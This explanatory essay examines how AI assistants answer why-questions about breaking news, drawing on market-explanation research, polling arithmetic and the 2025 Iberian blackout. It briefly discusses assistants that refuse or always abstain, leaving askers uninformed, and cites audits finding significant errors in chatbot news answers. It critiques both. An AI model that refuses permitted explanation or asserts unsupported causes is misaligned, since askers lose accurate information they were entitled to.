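# How an AI assistant should explain fast-moving events before the facts are in

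## What is being asked when someone asks why something just happened?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It uses a language model, a system that has learned to write from a very large body of text. People often ask assistants why-questions, which are questions about the causes of events, such as why the market fell today or why the lights are out. These are hardest to answer about breaking news, meaning events of the last hours or days whose main facts reporters and officials are still establishing. People often ask about the cause of such an event before anyone knows it.

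### Who asks chatbots about the news

A small but growing minority of people get news from chatbots. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of a yearly survey of news audiences by Oxford's Reuters Institute, puts weekly use at 10% globally, up from 7% in 2025. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest; in 2025, it was 15% among under-25s. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news.

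*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults get news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, and that 65% never do. The figures come from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, which surveyed 5,166 adults in late August 2026 (Atske, 2026, *News Platform Fact Sheet*). Press Gazette, a British trade publication, interprets the Reuters Institute's data as showing no rise in either the UK or the US. Both findings may be right, because the Reuters Institute counts weekly use and published in June, whereas Pew asked later in the year and counted anyone who answered "sometimes".

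Many more people see AI answers without going to a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises an international survey in which 57% of respondents had seen or used AI answers in a search engine in the past week. Fewer of those answers will have been about breaking news, because Google turns off its AI Overviews for some news searches, especially those about developing stories, and shows links to original reporting instead.

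For why-questions, people's reasons for using chatbots for news matter more than how many people use them. The Reuters Institute found that the most common reason was a wish for more depth or explanation, at 42%. The same share ask follow-up questions, which is about the closest these surveys come to counting why-questions. Another reason, given by 35%, is the sense that they can get an answer to any question, which won't be possible for some events. In Simon's figures, 72% of those who use AI for news trust what they get, but journalists who graded more than 3,000 answers for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found a significant issue in almost half.

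### Three questions, and what the asker takes for granted

Three invented questions cover most of the ground.

- "Why did the market fall 0.6% today?" Perhaps nothing in particular made it fall.
- "Why did the power fail across the region an hour ago?" Something certainly did, and engineers have not found it yet.
- "Why did the gunman do it?" The asker wants a motive, and people often go on disputing a motive long after they agree on what happened.

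The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, held that an explanation is an answer, rather than a statement or an argument as such, so understanding it requires understanding the question. A question's presuppositions are the statements that every direct answer to it implies. If someone is asked whether they wore the black hat or the white one yesterday, either answer implies that they wore one of the two. If they wore neither, the proper reply is to say so, which van Fraassen, following the logician Nuel Belnap, calls a corrective answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives a plainer example, in which someone asks whether there was a quorum at the meeting and is told that the meeting never took place. Most theorists do not count that as a direct answer, but it is clearly the right reply.

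For why-questions in particular, AcaWiki's *The pragmatic theory of explanation* lists three presuppositions in van Fraassen's theory: that the thing to be explained is true, that the alternatives to it are false, and that at least one fact is relevant in the way the asker wants. With news, the time of asking matters as well. Someone who asks why a thing has just happened normally takes for granted that:

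1. the event happened;
2. it happened as described;
3. it has a particular cause;
4. somebody can know that cause now.

Any of these assumptions can be false. Someone whose own fuse has blown, or who has read a hoax, may ask why the region lost power when it hasn't. The assistant can help by telling them that the grid operator reports no outage and suggesting that they check their building.

More often, something did happen, but not quite as the question describes it. Someone may ask why an index fell when it was down 0.6% at noon but closed level, or ask about a "gunman" who turned out to be two people. A question that assumes something untrue has a false premise, and assistants handle these badly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots that did well on accurate questions about real news did far worse when small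 details in the questions were altered. Even a careful person can ask such a question, because early reports change. Someone who read one at nine o'clock may be asking about a version that reporters had dropped by ten.

The person asking about the market believes that the fall had a particular cause, and that belief is the part of the question most likely to be wrong. Noise is variation that comes from many small influences or from chance, with no single cause worth naming. Even when a fall of 0.6% is noise, there are reasons behind it. It results from a great many orders to buy and sell, each placed for its own reason (a pension fund needs cash, a trader wants to hold less before a holiday), and on this day slightly more of them pushed prices down.

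Suppose an index's daily changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1%. The index will fall by 0.6% or more on about 27% of days, or about 69 days in a trading year of 252. The 1% is invented, and real markets do not follow the curve so neatly, but a fall of this size happens so often that its size alone is no evidence of a special cause. News might still have driven the fall on any given day. Judging how likely that is requires a base rate, which is how often something is true across similar cases before anyone looks at the details of this one. Here, the base rate would be the share of such days on which somebody found a particular cause.

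The power failure has a cause, but finding it takes time. Van Fraassen's presuppositions concern whether a true answer exists, and one can exist for weeks before anyone knows it. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger described an extreme form of this problem in 1966 and named it the p-predicament, with "p" for puzzle. Wikipedia's *Sylvain Bromberger* describes it as the state in which a question has a correct answer but every available answer is known to be false. Engineers can reach this state after ruling out the storm, the substation fire and the cyberattack. An hour after a blackout, they are more likely to have several possible causes and no data yet to choose between them. We may never learn why the gunman acted if he is dead and left nothing behind to explain it.

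These failures call for different replies. An assistant can truthfully say "nobody knows yet" about the blackout, but saying it about the market implies that a cause will be found, which may never happen. "There was no particular cause" might be true of the market, though it would be absurd about the blackout, and an assistant needs grounds for saying it just as it would for blaming the central bank.

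### Why this rather than that

Even when everything a question presupposes is true, its wording can leave open what the asker wants explained. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* considers the question of why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" is a fair answer to some versions of the question, but it doesn't explain why Adam, rather than Satan, ate the apple. Van Fraassen calls the set of relevant alternatives the contrast class. Philosophers disagree about how fundamental these contrasts are, and *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (2022) argues that "Why P?" and "Why P rather than Q?" come to the same thing when properly understood. Whichever view is right, the wording can still leave the intended contrast unclear to someone who has to answer. "Why did the gunman do it?" may mean why he attacked that building rather than another, why he acted this week rather than last year, or why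 he turned violent when others with the same grievance did not. A manifesto might answer the first question but neither of the others.

Contrast also helps to separate the different things people call "the cause". Suppose investigators of the blackout eventually report that a power line sagged into a tree and shut down, and that the network had so little spare capacity that neighbouring lines overloaded one after another. The sagging line is the trigger, the event that set off the blackout. The lack of spare capacity is the underlying cause, the standing condition that let a small fault become a large one. The trigger explains why the power failed at ten past two rather than the day before, while the underlying cause explains why a whole region went dark rather than one valley. Both explanations are true, but an assistant that gives only the trigger tells the reader little about whether it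 will happen again.

A motive, by contrast, is a person's reason for acting. A story by van Fraassen shows why motives are hard to settle. A guest complains that a tower's long shadow spoils his host's terrace. The host says he built the tower in 1930, where an ancestor had greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. The housemaid tells the guest that this is false. She says the tower marks the spot where the host killed a maid he had loved, and that he made it tall enough for its shadow to reach, every sunset, the terrace where he first declared his love. Nobody disputes the tower's height, the sun's course or the shadow's geometry, and these facts fit both accounts equally well. Police can likewise establish within hours where a gunman stood and what he fired without knowing his motive. They have to infer it from what he wrote and said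 and from how other people interpret it. Some of those people will have a stake in the interpretation, and any statement he left may be incomplete or self-serving.

Finally, two events may merely coincide in time. Inflation figures come out in the morning and the market slips in the afternoon. A headline that shares fell "after" the figures accurately describes only the order of events, but most readers will take it as an explanation. On any trading day, some piece of news will have come out before the fall, so there is always something that could be presented as the cause.

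### How an assistant can know about today

A language model gets most of its information from its training data, which is text that ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. On its own, the model has no information about later events, such as a blackout this afternoon, but it has learned what blackouts are generally like and what people have usually blamed for them.

An assistant needs live search to answer questions about today's events. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up documents when someone asks a question. It turns the question into search queries, fetches web pages, and adds passages from them to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes an answer from both, often with links. The answer depends on what the search finds, and breaking news is hard because the pages are few, may contradict one another, and may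 be out of date within the hour.

Suzgun and colleagues measured how much search contributes. Over fourteen days in February 2026, they gave six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting in six languages. The chatbots' knowledge cutoffs all fell before the test began. The models scored 89–97% with search and 51–61% when the researchers turned it off. Each question had five options, so random guessing would have scored 20%. The models did better than that without access to the day's news because they could often pick the answer that fitted what they had learned about the world. The same ability lets them produce a plausible cause for a blackout that nobody has yet explained.

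The high scores with search also need careful interpretation, because the questions were about figures, names, places and quotations that a journalist had already published. Better search will not find a cause that nobody has established.

### Calibration, abstention and restraint

An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true. If it offers a hundred explanations and attaches 70% confidence to each, about seventy should turn out to be right. Judging calibration requires many cases and waiting for the findings, so a single event, such as one blackout, can't show whether an assistant is well calibrated.

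An assistant abstains when it declines to give the requested answer, for example by replying that the cause is not yet known. An assistant that always abstains will never name a wrong cause, but it will be useless when the cause is plain.

Restraint means giving what is known without naming a cause, or a single cause, that the evidence does not support. Asked about the power failure, a restrained assistant might reply that power went out across three counties at ten past two, that the grid operator has confirmed a fault without giving its cause, and that power is returning in the north. The assistant can also mention possible causes, provided it labels them as possibilities and its confidence in them is calibrated.

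If an assistant refuses to discuss the shooting, the person learns nothing about the event and cannot tell whether the motive is unknown, disputed, or known and off limits. Google's practice of withholding AI Overviews from developing stories is milder, since the searcher still gets the reporting. But it depends on the type of search, so a searcher may get no summary even when the cause is already clear. An assistant has to become more or less cautious as the evidence changes. If it still calls the cause unknown after the grid operator has published a well-supported finding, its answer is out of date.

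## How often is there a cause that can be found the same day?

Financial markets are the best place to look for the base rate needed to answer the question about the 0.6% fall. Exchanges record prices minute by minute and news agencies time-stamp their reports, so researchers can compare thousands of moves with the news that came before them. Nobody has a list of the true causes to check explanations against, so researchers have measured how closely prices follow the news and how often journalists could give a reason for a move. Journalists could usually give a reason, at least for large moves, but the news accounts for much less of the movement than their reports suggest.

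### Big news and big moves

On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by 20% without any economic news that seemed to warrant it. In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1988), Cutler, Poterba and Summers asked whether that crash was an exception. They began with seven monthly series for 1926 to 1985, including industrial production, inflation, interest rates and company dividends. They predicted each series from the past values of all seven and counted the prediction errors as news.

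They then calculated how much of the variance in monthly share returns this news explained. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. At 100%, anyone who knew the news could work out every month's return exactly, and at 0%, knowing the news would not help.

The news explained about a fifth of the movement in share prices. A looser method that also included economic figures from the following two months, in case investors had anticipated them, raised the share to between 29% and 39%. That range probably overstates the effect of news, because a rise in share prices can itself lift the economy in the months that follow.

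Economic statistics leave out wars, elections and assassinations, so Cutler and colleagues also collected 49 major events between 1941 and 1987. They kept only events that the *New York Times* ran as its lead story and that its business pages described as affecting the market, so the sample favours large reactions. The S&P index of large US companies rose or fell by an average of 1.46% on those days, compared with 0.56% on all days. It fell by 4.4% on the first trading day after Pearl Harbor and by 6.6% after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, but moved by only 0.02% after the killing of US Marines in Lebanon in 1983. News this big is rare, and the researchers doubted that it could explain the market movements that economic statistics had not.

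The researchers also took the fifty largest one-day moves since 1946 and looked up the reasons that the *New York Times* gave for them. Some reasons are convincing, such as Harry Truman's defeat of Thomas Dewey in the 1948 election. But when the index fell by 6.7% on 3 September 1946, the paper reported "no basic reason for the assault on prices". It attributed a 3.4% rise in June 1962 mainly to prices having fallen for so long that a rally was due. The researchers judged that the news cited on most of the fifty days was not particularly important, and they found nothing more convincing in newspapers from the surrounding days.

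Cutler and colleagues suggest that if news didn't move prices on those days, investors may have changed their minds about information they already had. They also point out that many investors treat the price itself as evidence of what a share is worth, so a modest amount of buying or selling can move prices a long way before other investors trade against it. In either case, an assistant wouldn't find the cause in the day's headlines. The researchers concede that nobody can rule out that traders reacted to news that researchers missed, but they think news important enough to move the whole market would have left some trace.

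In *R²* (1988), Richard Roll asked a similar question about individual companies. He tried to explain the returns of large US companies in hindsight, using general economic influences and the returns of other companies in the same industry. These factors explained about 35% of the variance in monthly returns and only about 20% in daily returns. Roll then removed the days around any report on the company in the financial press. If those reports lay behind the unexplained movement, the fit should have improved a lot, but it improved only slightly. Much of the movement that economic and industry factors couldn't explain happened on days when the press had printed nothing about the company.

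### What journalists wrote the next day

The fullest record of how often people find a reason comes from newspapers. *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021; revised 2025) covers every day from 1900 to 2023 on which the US market rose or fell by at least 2.5%. There were 1,179 of these jumps, or 3.5% of trading days. That is about nine in an average year, although 2020 had 36 and 2023 had none. The paper also covers jumps in 18 other countries, which brings the total to 8,049.

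For each US jump, trained readers read articles that six major newspapers had published before the market reopened. They sorted the journalist's main reason into one of 17 categories, such as economic news, company earnings, monetary policy or "unknown", and graded how confident the journalist sounded. A typical US jump had eight to ten separate readings. Before starting, readers had to pass a test on 50 articles that the researchers had already classified.

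Journalists gave no identifiable reason for 17% of the US jumps. That share has fallen from about 35% to 10% over the past 90 years in both the US and the UK, and is 10.5% for US jumps since 1980. On these figures, an assistant asked about a 3% fall today can expect journalists to give a reason in the next morning's papers about nine times in ten.

Smaller moves are harder to explain. Baker and colleagues compared the jumps from 1945 to 2019 with 389 days when the market moved by between 2% and 2.5%. Journalists offered no explanation in 9.6% of accounts of the jumps and 17.2% of accounts of the smaller moves. In a small random sample of days without a jump, the figure was 43%. That figure is the nearest thing to a base rate for the question about a 0.6% fall, and it applies to most days when someone might ask, since more than 96% of trading days have no jump. The days that professional reporters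 couldn't explain are also an obvious source of test questions for an assistant.

These figures record what journalists believed, or at least were willing to print, and the reasons they gave may be wrong. On 26 December 2018, the US market rose 5%. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that investors and traders "were left scratching their heads". The *New York Times* credited early reports of strong holiday shopping, while the *Los Angeles Times* offered three explanations, including a late report that a US delegation would travel to China. Someone who read only the *New York Times* would have thought the cause was known.

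Such disagreement is common. Since 1980, two readings of the *Wall Street Journal*'s coverage of the same jump have agreed on the main reason 78% of the time. Across all the papers, agreement drops to 58%, and for 1900 to 1979 it was 46%. These rates are still far above chance, which would produce 19% in the later period and 13% in the earlier one. Baker and colleagues also compared their classifications with the reasons Cutler and colleagues took from the *New York Times* for the fifty largest post-war moves, and the main reasons matched for 65% of them.

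There is good evidence that next-day explanations of large market moves tend to be right about the kind of cause. Jumps that journalists blamed on monetary policy came disproportionately on the day of a Federal Reserve rate-setting meeting or the day after, and jumps blamed on politics clustered after elections. The researchers also looked at days when the reported reason should have affected one industry more than the rest, as news of a bank bailout should affect banks. On days when that industry was banking, bank shares moved by about an extra 0.8% for every 1% that the market moved. These checks don't show that the explanation for any single day is correct, and they don't cover ordinary days.

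Baker and colleagues attribute the fall in unexplained jumps to better economic statistics, more openness about company results, cheaper communication and more professional financial reporting. They leave open whether the size of price moves now fits the news any better. Journalists may simply have become more willing to name a cause, which would lower the count of unexplained jumps even if causes were no easier to find.

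The timing of a move within the day is a useful clue to its cause. On 18 April 2001, the Federal Reserve announced a surprise rate cut and the market jumped by more than 3% almost immediately, so the cause was clear the same day. To see whether this held generally, Baker and colleagues divided each jump day since 1985 into 26 intervals and measured how much of the day's movement came in the largest one. The more concentrated the movement, the more clearly and consistently journalists explained it. A slide that lasts all afternoon gives no such clue. Journalists also found jumps harder to explain when the market was already volatile, which is probably when people are more likely to ask for a cause.

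### Predicting a move and explaining it afterwards

A journalist writing at the close already knows which way the market went, and so does an assistant answering a question that evening. Both are producing a post-hoc explanation, an account of causes fitted to an outcome that is already known. Suppose a company announces a large new factory. A writer could attribute a rise in its shares to growth or a fall to the factory's cost. Either explanation would sound sensible, so its plausibility is little evidence that the factory moved the shares.

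Researchers can measure how much the news contributes by hiding the outcome, asking for a prediction, and then checking how much better the explanation gets once the outcome is visible. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini et al., 2026) did this for S&P 500 companies between January and July 2026. It used decision models, which are language models that take a text and a set of fixed questions and return a probability for each possible answer. The two relevant here are Laya-Fin, which the researchers trained on earlier news and prices, and a commercial model the paper calls d1-ultra. The models received recent news about each company with names, dates and price moves removed, so that their predictions would depend on the news itself.

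The analysis went in steps:

1. The researchers removed the part of each stock's daily move that came from the market and its industry. These account for 25.3% of the total variance. What remains is the stock's own move, and all the later percentages are shares of that remainder.
2. They gave the models the news published before the market opened, and measured how well the models' answers predicted the stock's own move that day.
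3. They repeated this with all of the day's news up to the close.
4. They showed d1-ultra the move that had actually taken place, asked it to explain the move, and measured how much of the variance its answers now accounted for.

The statistical formulas that turned answers into predicted moves were fitted on data from 2025 and scored on data from 2026. Scoring on data not used in the fitting, called out-of-sample testing, prevents a formula from getting credit for chance patterns.

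| What the model had been given | Laya-Fin | d1-ultra |
|---|---|---|
| News from before the open | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| All of the day's news | 0.25% | 0.82% |
| The day's news and the move itself | not tested | 15.8% |

Suppose a stock's own daily moves have a standard deviation of 2%. Knowing everything that d1-ultra extracted from the day's news would reduce the standard deviation of the unexplained part to about 1.99%. The explanations d1-ultra gave after seeing the move would reduce it to about 1.84%, but they are of no use to anyone who doesn't already know what happened.

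The news was the same in the last two rows of the table, but the explained share rose about nineteenfold because d1-ultra could now fit its answer to the outcome. On days when a company had news, the share reached 37.5%. Some of the increase may reflect real understanding, since a price move can show which of several news items investors cared about.

Dehkordi and colleagues therefore also tested whether the price moves d1-ultra explained lasted better than the ones it couldn't explain. Earlier research had found that moves accompanied by news tend to continue, while moves without identifiable news tend to reverse. If d1-ultra had correctly identified the moves caused by news, those moves should have lasted better. They didn't, and if anything they reversed slightly more. This is evidence against the explanations but doesn't refute them, because if the market absorbed the news fully on the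 first day, even a correctly explained move wouldn't be expected to continue.

Company news can still be relevant to prices despite this result. The commercial models' readings of the morning's news lined up modestly but reliably with how stocks had moved between the previous close and the open. They had no relation to moves after the open, so opening prices already reflected whatever the models had extracted from the news. The probabilities that the commercial models gave for a rise, a fall or no move over the next five days were also well above the rate at which those predictions came true.

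Decision models choose among set answers and, unlike chatbots, do not write prose or search the web, so 0.82% is not a score for ChatGPT or Claude. The models saw only headlines and short extracts, with at most six items per company, and a reader with the full articles might do better. The test covered seven months and only large, closely followed companies. Even with the names removed, the commercial models picked the right company out of four in 62% to 74% of trials, compared with 28% for a guess that ignored the text. Those models came out after the test period, so they may have learned what happened during it. That would tend to raise their scores, which makes the low figures for news alone harder to dismiss.

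Two of the study's authors are affiliated with Zanista AI, which develops the news feed the study used, and another with TailState Intelligence, which prepared the data. A company that sells news to traders would presumably want the study to find that news predicts prices, so the main finding goes against that commercial interest.

Kelly, Su and Zhang (2026) return to Roll's question forty years later, this time for the market as a whole. *Explaining Realized Returns* uses generative AI to explain market returns from the reasons given in daily market summaries. The writers of those summaries know how the day ended, so a close fit between reasons and returns would show that the summaries describe the market's moves well, but not that the same news, read before the outcome was known, pointed to those moves.

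### Where the news explains more

The case for news as a cause is stronger than the figures from Dehkordi and colleagues suggest, because researchers may have been counting the wrong news and because some days have far more relevant news than others.

In *Information, Trading, and Volatility* (2019), Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues compared news with the volatility in companies' own share prices. Many articles about a company have no bearing on what it is worth, so the researchers used text-analysis software to pick out reports of events that affect its value, such as a merger or a legal ruling. These reports accounted for 49.6% of the volatility overnight, when the exchange is closed and companies make many of their announcements, and 12.4% during trading hours.

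That is very different from less than 1%, but volatility is how far a price moves, regardless of direction. A court ruling can make a stock much more likely to move sharply without making it obvious whether it will rise or fall. Dehkordi and colleagues required their models to get both the direction and the size right, which is much harder. An assistant can therefore have strong evidence that a ruling moved a company's shares but only weak evidence about why investors took it badly.

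Earnings announcements are the clearest case of a day with relevant news. Several times a year, a listed company publishes its profits and its managers take analysts' questions, so everyone knows when the news will arrive and which company it concerns. For decades, researchers have explained the market's reaction with the earnings surprise, the gap between the reported profit and analysts' forecasts. In *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, Koijen and Levy (2026) estimate that such standard measures explain 8% of the variance in that reaction.

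The researchers tested whether AI could do better by giving language models the transcript of each announcement as it came out and asking them how the market would react. The market had not yet reacted, so no model could have learned the outcome in training. According to *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*, published by Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers work, the test used three leading models and covered nearly 2,000 announcements in late 2025.

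With the full transcripts, the models and the earnings surprise together explained 11% to 16% of the variance. Koijen and Levy then let the systems learn from their errors by building up a rulebook in plain English, which raised the figure to about 17%, and to 19% for the best model. One method for refining the instructions produced the rule that record profits and 20% growth should count as neutral, because good results are normally "priced in", meaning that investors already expected them. Experienced investors would recognise the idea. A headline about record profits therefore explains little by itself, since shares may rise or fall after it and a commentator can readily explain either move.

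Koijen and Levy's systems explained nearly 20% of the variation, close to the 15.8% that d1-ultra reached, but their result is more impressive because they worked from the announcement alone, while d1-ultra had seen the move. It shows that language models can extract real information about causes from a long and detailed source. But the conditions suited explanation unusually well, since the systems had a full transcript of an event that plainly concerned the company, and such events happen on only a few days a year. Even then, more than 80% of the variation remained unexplained. The share that systems can explain may well rise, because the researchers have opened the test to outside competitors, with a trading firm as sponsor.

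For an assistant, the kind of day matters more than any single figure for how often a cause can be found. If a company's shares drop 12% within minutes of its results, the results are very probably the cause, and it would be unhelpful not to say so. If the same shares drift down 1% on a day with no announcement, most of the evidence suggests that a headline the assistant finds by searching had little to do with it.

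### Two polls and a two-point fall

The same problem arises outside markets, and anyone can do the calculation for opinion polls. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people puts a government's support at 50%, and another poll of 1,000 a month later puts it at 48%. Somebody asks an assistant why support fell. The government will have done something unpopular during the month, and a search will find commentators who blame it for the fall.

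Each poll uses a random sample, so its result would vary from one sample to the next even if nobody changed their mind. The standard error measures how much. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is about 1.58 percentage points when *p* is 0.5 and *n* is 1,000. The change between two such polls includes the sampling error of both. Because the samples are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the change is √(1.58² + 1.58²), or about 2.2 points.

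A fall of two points is therefore smaller than the typical chance difference between two such polls. If support had not changed, the second poll would still come out at least two points lower about 19% of the time, and the two polls would differ by at least two points in either direction about 37% of the time. By the usual standard, which allows a false alarm in one comparison out of twenty, the gap would have to reach about 4.4 points to count as evidence of a change. For a two-point fall to meet that standard, each poll would need about 4,800 people.

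The fall can be explained without a cause, although there may still be one. The two polls are consistent with anything from a real drop of about six points to a real rise of about two, so they do not show that opinion held steady either. Polls are also less precise than this calculation assumes, because the people who agree to answer differ from those who refuse, and pollsters have to adjust for that.

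The market did fall 0.6%, but support may not have fallen at all, so an assistant that replies with the month's scandals may be explaining something that did not happen. A newspaper that ran such a poll every week could expect about ten falls of two points or more in a year when nobody changed their mind, and each would come in a week with some political news to blame.

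## When there is a real cause, how often is the first explanation wrong?

The main risk in explaining a blackout, an air crash or a shooting is answering before investigators have had time to work. Such events have a cause, so there is little risk of explaining noise. No well-established figure shows how often first explanations of them prove wrong. The better evidence comes from completed expert investigations, whose findings can be compared with the claims made in the first hours. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal is an unusually well-documented example.

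### The first day and a half

The power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the investigation web page of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

The first false explanation appeared 23 minutes later. It was a Portuguese text, made to look like a CNN article, that falsely quoted Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as blaming a Russian cyberattack. *Disinformation about the blackout went around the world*, by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, traces the invented quotation from Facebook to WhatsApp and into several other languages. The quotation kept circulating after the Commission and CNN Portugal had disowned it. Jones (2025), in *Iberian Peninsula blackout sparks spread of false theories online*, names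 Alvise Pérez, a member of the European Parliament, among those who spread it.

Some real officials also suspected an attack. Juan Manuel Moreno, who heads the regional government of Andalusia, said that "a blackout of this magnitude can only be due to a cyberattack". He was relying on the region's own cybersecurity centre and had no support from national agencies (Finch, 2025, *‘A blackout of this magnitude can only be caused by a cyberattack’*). Portugal's national centre had seen no evidence of an attack. A Portuguese minister, Manuel Castro Almeida, more cautiously called an attack possible but unconfirmed. RTP Madeira reported that he thought the scale was compatible with one because the outage covered several countries, including Germany. Germany had not lost power. Both men were reasoning from the size of the blackout, which is weak evidence of an attack because a grid can fail on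 that scale without one.

At 16:01, the Chinese state channel CGTN attributed the blackout to a "rare atmospheric phenomenon", citing Portugal's grid operator, REN. The fuller explanation was that extreme temperature changes in inland Spain had made high-voltage lines oscillate. Sky News published the claim at 16:03, the BBC at 16:07 and CNN Portugal, which credited a Reuters alert, at 16:08.

REN told the news agency AFP the next day that it had never issued the statement, and Reuters and other outlets corrected their reports. Maldita.es could not independently confirm that Reuters had sent the alert, although Reuters told another fact-checking outlet that it had deleted the alert. Spain's weather agency had recorded nothing unusual. On 7 May, Maldita.es found that the BBC and Sky News had still not corrected their articles.

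REN did issue a real statement that Monday afternoon. Live Science's *What is 'induced atmospheric vibration' and did it really cause power outages* quotes it as describing a large voltage fluctuation in the Spanish grid while Portugal was importing Spanish power. That turned out to be correct, but REN did not explain why the voltage fluctuated. Anyone who searched at ten past four would have found several well-known outlets blaming the weather, and might have taken their agreement as independent confirmation. An assistant could easily have done the same, even if it made no other errors.

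Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, named no cause that day. In La Moncloa's *Declaración del presidente del Gobierno tras la reunión extraordinaria* (2025), a transcript from his office, he described a strong oscillation in the European grid, asked people not to speculate and did not rule out any hypothesis. That night, in La Moncloa's *Declaración del presidente del Gobierno tras la segunda reunión* (2025), he reported that 15 gigawatts of generation, about 60% of the country's demand, was lost in five seconds, and that specialists did not yet know why. A reader would have learned more about the blackout from that second statement alone than from any of the explanations then circulating.

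On Tuesday, Eduardo Prieto, director of operations at the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, ruled out a computer intrusion. Ara's *Red Eléctrica rules out a cyberattack as the cause* (2025) reports that he did so "definitively". But Clark and Weise (2025), in *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout*, quote him relying on "the analyses we have been able to carry out so far" and report that he called the conclusions preliminary. His conclusion proved right, but Ara's report made him sound more certain than he was.

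Sánchez did not rule out an attack because the government wanted to examine the generating companies' computer records as well as Red Eléctrica's. Spain's High Court opened its own inquiry into sabotage. Yet in the same appearance, after warning that haste leads to error, Sánchez dismissed two other explanations, although denying a cause also requires evidence. He said there had been no problem of excess renewables, and that people who blamed a lack of nuclear power were either lying or ignorant. La Moncloa's *Comparecencia del presidente del Gobierno tras las reuniones* (2025) records his reasons, which were that the grid had often run normally in similar conditions and that demand had been fairly low.

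He also corrected the time of the failure to 12:33, saying he had given it as 12:31 the day before. The edited official transcript of Monday night's statement already reads 12:33, so even an original source may not preserve exactly what someone said.

Meanwhile, many news outlets and social media users blamed renewable energy. Solar panels had been supplying 59% of Spain's electricity when the grid failed, and Prieto himself thought that the location of the first losses, in the south-west, might point to solar plants. Science Feedback's *What caused Iberia's blackout?* (2025) describes a more technical version of the argument. Engineers saw in public data that the grid's frequency, which is how often the alternating current completes a cycle, had dropped as the grid collapsed. Heavy spinning turbines help keep the frequency steady in a way that solar panels do not, so commentators suspected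 that too few turbines had been running. They based this explanation on real measurements, but only on those that happened to be public.

### Eleven months of investigation

The official accounts came out over the following eleven months.

| Date | Time since the blackout | Account of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | 1 day | Red Eléctrica: two sudden losses of generation, for unknown reasons |
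| 14 May 2025 | 16 days | Energy minister: no evidence of a cyberattack on the grid operator |
| 17 June 2025 | 7 weeks | Spanish government: a voltage surge, with several technical causes |
| 18 June 2025 | 7 weeks | Red Eléctrica: a voltage surge, with faults among the generators |
| 3 October 2025 | 5 months | European expert panel: the sequence of events, without root causes |
| 20 March 2026 | Almost 11 months | European expert panel: many interacting factors |

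*Spanish Minister rules out cyberattack as reason for April’s blackout* (PV Tech, 2025) reports that in May the energy minister, Sara Aagesen, ruled out a cyberattack only on Red Eléctrica, the grid operator. In June she ruled out a cyberattack as the cause altogether. She said the government's committee had finished in 49 days, about half the time allowed (La Moncloa, 2025). According to Euronews (2025), one cause the committee identified was poor planning by the grid operator, which had not replaced a power plant that was supposed to help balance fluctuations.

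Red Eléctrica (2025) disagreed, maintaining that its calculations had been sound, that some generators had disconnected when they should not have, and that others had not met their duty to control voltage. Within two months, then, both parties accepted that a voltage surge had brought down the grid, but each blamed others for it. In late June, an assistant could have stated the surge with some confidence but would have had to report fault as a dispute between interested parties.

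ENTSO-E's panel began work on 12 May, led by experts from Austria and Hungary, whose grids the blackout had not affected. It first gathered data from operators and generators, reconstructed the event, and published the result in October. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) announced this factual report and left the analysis of root causes to the final report. After 16 meetings, the panel's 49 members concluded that there was "not a single root cause", according to the slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports at least 15 contributing factors.

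Voltage in a grid behaves a little like pressure in a water main. Operators hold it down by having generators and other equipment absorb reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Shortly after noon, the Spanish grid went through two bouts of oscillation. Operators calmed them, but the measures they used raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range.

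That range left little room for error. Spain allows its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, while Portugal stops at 420, and the Spanish limit is close to the level at which generators disconnect to protect themselves. Several safeguards then fell short:

- Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage rose.
- Conventional plants were supposed to help control voltage, but their support was not effective.
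- Engineers had to connect shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of that capacity was in use.

From 12:32:57, generators began to disconnect. Those that had been absorbing reactive power no longer did, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Three large losses removed about 2,000 megawatts in 20 seconds. Automatic systems cut off some customers to save the rest, but that could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage.

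This account includes neither a cyberattack nor the weather. The claim about renewables is harder to judge. The first large losses were of solar and wind plants, as Prieto had suspected, but the panel treats those losses as part of a cascade in which high voltage caused generators to disconnect from the grid. Frequency began to drop at 12:33:19, after all three losses, so the commentators had mistaken an effect of the losses for their cause.

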